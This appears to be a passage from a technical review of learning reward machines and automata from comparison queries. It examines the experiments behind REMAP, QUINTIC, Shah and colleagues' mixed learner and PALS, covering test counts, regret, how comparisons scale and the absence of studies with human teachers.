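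The number of tests needed depends heavily on the task. Suppose a task has $k$ steps, each step needs one proposition that holds in half of the random events, and only the last step earns a reward. An early proposal is the machine that always outputs 0. Because the teacher compares last outputs, a sequence exposes the error only if it ends exactly on the rewarded step.

A sequence makes its next step before it ends with probability $p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.8\,p$, which gives $p = 5/6$. It must also continue after each of the first $k-1$ steps and stop after the last, so a random sequence exposes the machine with probability

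$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^k \cdot 0.8^{\,k-1} \cdot 0.2.$$

For $k = 2$, as in the Coffee task, this is 1 in 9. For $k = 10$ it is about 1 in 230. The table shows how often the teacher would accept the all-zero machine:

| Tests per query | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 90% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 65% |
| 500 | practically never | 11% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 1.3% |

The experiments also use the same number of tests for every query in a run, whereas the PAC theorem assumes a number that grows with each query. A fixed number still gives a guarantee if the run has few queries. With 500 tests per query and at most ten queries, the chance of returning a machine that errs on more than 1% of random sequences is at most $10 \cdot 0.99^{500} \approx 6.6\%$. With 25 tests per query, the same bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Recovering the true machine is a stricter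 standard than the theorem's, which allows a small error.

Many of the random sequences contain events that cannot occur. Suppose a patrol task has four rooms and one proposition for being in each. An agent can be in at most one room, so only 5 of the 16 events can occur, but the teacher draws all 16 equally often. At most one in twelve of its sequences is then possible, and three quarters of those consist of a single event. The learner therefore spends much of its effort getting the machine right for events the agent will never see.

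### The effect on the agent

An error in the learned machine matters only if it changes what the agent does, so Hsiung and colleagues also measure policy regret, the reward an agent loses by training on the learned machine instead of the true one. They train agents with a version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, that also learns from what would have happened in the reward machine's other states. Each agent trains for 200,000 steps in OfficeWorld or 2 million in CraftWorld. For each task, they compare the average reward per step of 100 agents trained on the true machine with that of 1,000 agents trained on the learned machines, ten agents per run of REMAP.

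Average regret falls to 0 on all tasks as the number of tests grows. This agrees with the other measure, since a run that recovers the true machine has no regret apart from training noise. Regret can also reach 0 before a run recovers the true machine, because an error in a state that no agent visits does not add to regret.

Regret is hard to compare between tasks because it is measured in reward per step. If the best episode lasts 100 steps and earns a reward of 1, even an agent that never succeeds has a regret of only 0.01. The definition also implies, but does not state, that both groups of agents should be scored with the true rewards. If each agent were scored with its own machine, a learned machine with rewards that are too high could produce negative regret.

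### Comparisons per sequence

To measure how REMAP scales, Hsiung and colleagues count its comparisons against the number $N$ of different sequences in the final table. For the runs with exact equivalence queries, they fit the curve

$$C = 0.2114 \cdot N \ln N$$

with $R^2 = 0.993$. L* would need $N$ membership queries to fill the same table. The coefficient 0.2114 may look as if comparisons were cheaper, but $\ln N$ outgrows it. The fitted number of comparisons is greater than $N$ once $\ln N$ exceeds $1/0.2114 \approx 4.73$, which happens at about 113 sequences.

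| Sequences | Values for L* | Comparisons from the fit | Fewest comparisons possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,460 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19,471 | 9,999 |

The last column follows from the learner's need to know how every pair of sequences ranks. A chain of comparisons must connect any two sequences, so $N$ sequences need at least $N-1$ comparisons. Below about 110 sequences, the fitted curve is lower than this minimum, so it can't be accurate for small tables. In the run on *a\*b* with 14 sequences, for example, the curve gives 8 comparisons, but REMAP needs at least 13.

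The coefficient also depends on the base of the logarithm. The same curve has a coefficient of 0.15 with base 2 and 0.49 with base 10, so a value below 1 is not evidence of efficiency.

The fitted number of comparisons is small mainly because many sequences tie. If all $N$ sequences had different values, each comparison would have two possible answers, and the learner would have to tell $N!$ orders apart, which takes at least $\log_2 N!$ comparisons on average. For 10,000 sequences, that is about 118,000 comparisons, six times the fitted number. But once a sequence ties with the pivot, quicksort never compares it again, so with $k$ different outputs, one sort compares each sequence with at most $k$ pivots. These tasks have few distinct rewards, and a task with 50 of them would probably need more comparisons per sequence.

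The high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the growth follows $N \ln N$. Between 1,000 and 10,000 sequences, $\ln N$ increases by only a third, so other curves that grow slightly faster than $N$ would fit almost as well.

At 10,000 sequences, REMAP would save work only if a comparison took a person less than about half the effort of naming a value. REMAP makes significantly more comparisons with sampled equivalence queries than with exact ones, which Hsiung and colleagues attribute to the sampling. A likely reason is that random counterexamples are often longer than necessary, which enlarges the table.

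### QUINTIC on 25 automata

Hsiung and colleagues (2024) test QUINTIC on 25 target automata with different numbers of states and events, using all four ways of combining outputs: sums, discounted sums, products and classification (REMAP's last-output ranking). The teacher uses the same rule to compare sequences and to give counterexamples, and it checks proposed machines exactly.

The experiments cover four versions of the learner, with strong or weak feedback and with or without the extra solver objective that favours closed and consistent tables. Each version runs 100 times on each target. The baseline is REMAP, which solves an easier problem because it only receives last-output comparisons with strong feedback.

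QUINTIC learns all 25 targets under all four rules. On average it needs at least as many comparisons as REMAP, partly because it has to keep every prefix of a suffix in the table. It also collects many more inequalities, since after a wrong guess it extends the table and queries the new sequences. The number of equivalence queries depends on the target.

The rules differ mostly in how many pairs of variables they leave undecided for the solver to guess. Classification leaves none and needs the fewest calls to the solver. Discounted sums and products generally leave the most. On some targets with discounted sums, the solver handles over 1,000 undecided pairs at once, although the learner usually makes no more than 50 guesses in total. Products also have polynomial constraints. Taking logarithms would turn the products into sums, but Z3 does not support logarithms.

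On all but trivial targets, QUINTIC spends more time in the solver than REMAP, even under classification, where both learners receive the same kind of comparison. QUINTIC passes these comparisons to a general solver instead of merging ties directly. REMAP is therefore the better choice when the teacher is known to make last-output comparisons.

Strong feedback usually shortens the time spent in the solver but does not necessarily reduce the number of guesses. Hsiung and colleagues explain that learning an exact value does not always leave fewer solutions than learning only that a guessed value is wrong.

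The extra objective slightly reduces the number of variables, guesses, undecided pairs and inequalities, but each solver call takes longer. On some targets, combining this objective with weak feedback makes the total solver time especially long.

### What happens without QUINTIC's safeguards

Hsiung and colleagues (2024) also remove parts of QUINTIC to see which ones matter. Without the limit on consecutive guesses, the learner still finds all 25 targets under sums, discounted sums and classification. In practice, only products need the limit, and they need it even with the extra objective.

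They also stop the learner from adding counterexamples to the table. The search remains complete in theory, since the learner can still add the shortest missing sequences, but in practice the program runs out of memory on some targets and cannot learn them.

This is because, with eight possible events, a learner that adds the shortest sequences first may have to go through all 37,449 sequences of up to five events before it reaches a useful one of length six. A counterexample of length six would add only its six prefixes and their 48 extensions.

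### How many labels do comparisons save?

REMAP and QUINTIC replace all membership queries with comparisons. Shah and colleagues let the learner ask for either a label or a comparison, and measure how many labels it can avoid. When totaling the queries, they count each comparison as 1 and vary how much a label counts.

The main example is a robot that moves over coloured tiles. It already knows that it must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and it has to learn that after touching water it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The simulated teacher ranks sequences randomly but consistently with their membership in the target language, and it calls about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. When the learner proposes a wrong automaton, the teacher returns a random string that the proposed and correct automata classify differently.

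Each time the weight assigned to a label doubles, the learner replaces some labels with comparisons, at about 2.03 comparisons per label. At this rate, the exchange lowers the weighted total of queries only if a label counts for more than about two comparisons. A variant of L* needs 11 labels on this task. The mixed learner needs fewer than 11 once a label is weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, but it asks more questions overall.

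The other set of targets comes from a car that learns how its passenger likes to travel. An acceptable trip takes at most a certain time and keeps at least a certain distance from other cars. Each label rules out a region of possible limits. If the passenger accepts a ten-minute trip that came within two metres of another car, the time limit must be at least ten minutes and the distance limit at most two metres. Over 100 random targets, the learner needs about 2.4 comparisons for each label it saves. (The paper uses "membership queries" for both quantities, which must be a slip.) When labels are easy to get, adding comparisons sometimes even increases the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the greedy choice of questions and to settings they tuned for labels that are hard to get.

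An appendix reports results for the Tomita languages, seven small languages often used to test automata learning. Here the teacher follows a hand-designed ranking instead of a random one. The table shows averages over 20 runs when a label costs 8. The last two columns combine labels and comparisons into one cost, which the paper does not do.

| Language | Labels, no comparisons | Labels, mixed learner | Comparisons, mixed learner | Cost, labels only | Cost, mixed |
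|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

The mixed learner uses fewer labels than the label-only learner on every language, but on languages 4 and 7 it makes so many comparison queries that its total cost is higher at all four label prices that Shah and colleagues tried (1, 2, 4 and 8). On language 5, its cost is less than half that of the label-only learner. Both learners make the same number of equivalence queries, so these don't affect the comparison between them.

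The number of questions depends on the kind of target more than on its size. In one series, the targets accept strings whose length is a multiple of some number. With 40 states and a label price of 8, the learner needs 11.3 labels and 31.4 comparisons on average, but it also uses 22.6 equivalence queries, which provide much of the information. Another series varies the limit in language 4, which forbids more than two zeros in a row. With only six states, the learner needs 23.6 labels and 218.6 comparisons.

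Shah and colleagues also test a teacher that sometimes answers wrongly, which the experiments on REMAP and QUINTIC do not. They flip a share of the answers at random while the learner works on language 6, and the learner needs more questions as the error rate rises. Random errors are easier to handle than a misunderstanding of the task, because a person who misunderstands may give wrong answers that are consistent with each other, and the learner would not drop those.

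### PALS on games

Fishell and colleagues tested PALS on Taxi Driver, a Gymnasium reinforcement learning environment in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. They also compared it with Q-learning and Monte Carlo tree search on a set of game-theoretic benchmarks. Only an abstract is public so far, and it gives no scores, question counts or policy sizes, so we can't yet tell how well PALS performs on these games.

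The full results will need to account for the different information each method receives. Q-learning gets a reward for each move and has to discover good play from these rewards, while PALS can ask an oracle which of two continuations is better. If the oracle has a good deal of knowledge about the game built in, PALS could win with few moves because it gets that knowledge from the oracle's answers. Reporting the number of oracle questions next to the number of game steps would show how much PALS relies on the oracle.

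### No tests with people

No published experiment appears to have had people answer the comparisons of an L*-type learner, so the case for using comparisons with people depends on research about other tasks. Shah and colleagues, for example, cite studies in robot learning, medical imaging and developmental research to argue that people find comparing easier than labeling and make fewer mistakes doing it, but comparing two X-ray images is quite different from comparing two strings of events.

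Typical experiments with people differ from these simulations. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a study of robot learning, 15 participants compared simulated robot movements and 12 compared those of a real Fetch robot. Participants had to choose one of the two movements, so they could not report the ties that REMAP needs. Before they started, they also ranked the relevant features in plain language to make their answers more consistent. The learner only had to estimate reward parameters, so a wrong answer would shift an estimate instead of permanently merging two states.

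Smith and Wang have a closer aim in *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, where they use weighted automata to infer the structure of a task from pairwise human preferences. But their method relies on feedback about behaviour the robot has shown, and an observation table also needs answers about sequences that nobody could observe. In the patrol example with four rooms, for every listed prefix, 11 of the 16 extensions end with the agent in several rooms at once.

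Equivalence queries are at least as difficult. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) avoids them on the grounds that non-expert users cannot judge whether a learned specification captures exactly what they want. It asks users for labels and for hints in ordinary language instead. Replacing the exact check with random tests would not help much, since even ten queries with 500 tests each would require a person to judge 5,000 sequences.

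Even a very careful person would probably give REMAP at least one wrong answer. At 1,000 sequences, the fitted curve gives about 1,460 comparisons. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 77% of runs contain at least one wrong answer. Some errors would be harmless, but a single false tie can make it impossible to find the machine.

Researchers could run a first experiment with people without a learner, by explaining the rules of the Coffee task to participants and asking them to compare pairs from the 27 sequences in its final table. Since the true machine is known, they could measure how often participants report a tie when the outputs are equal. They could also measure how often participants give the same answer when asked again and how often they refuse to answer. Refusals seem most likely for the 18 sequences that continue after the coffee has arrived.
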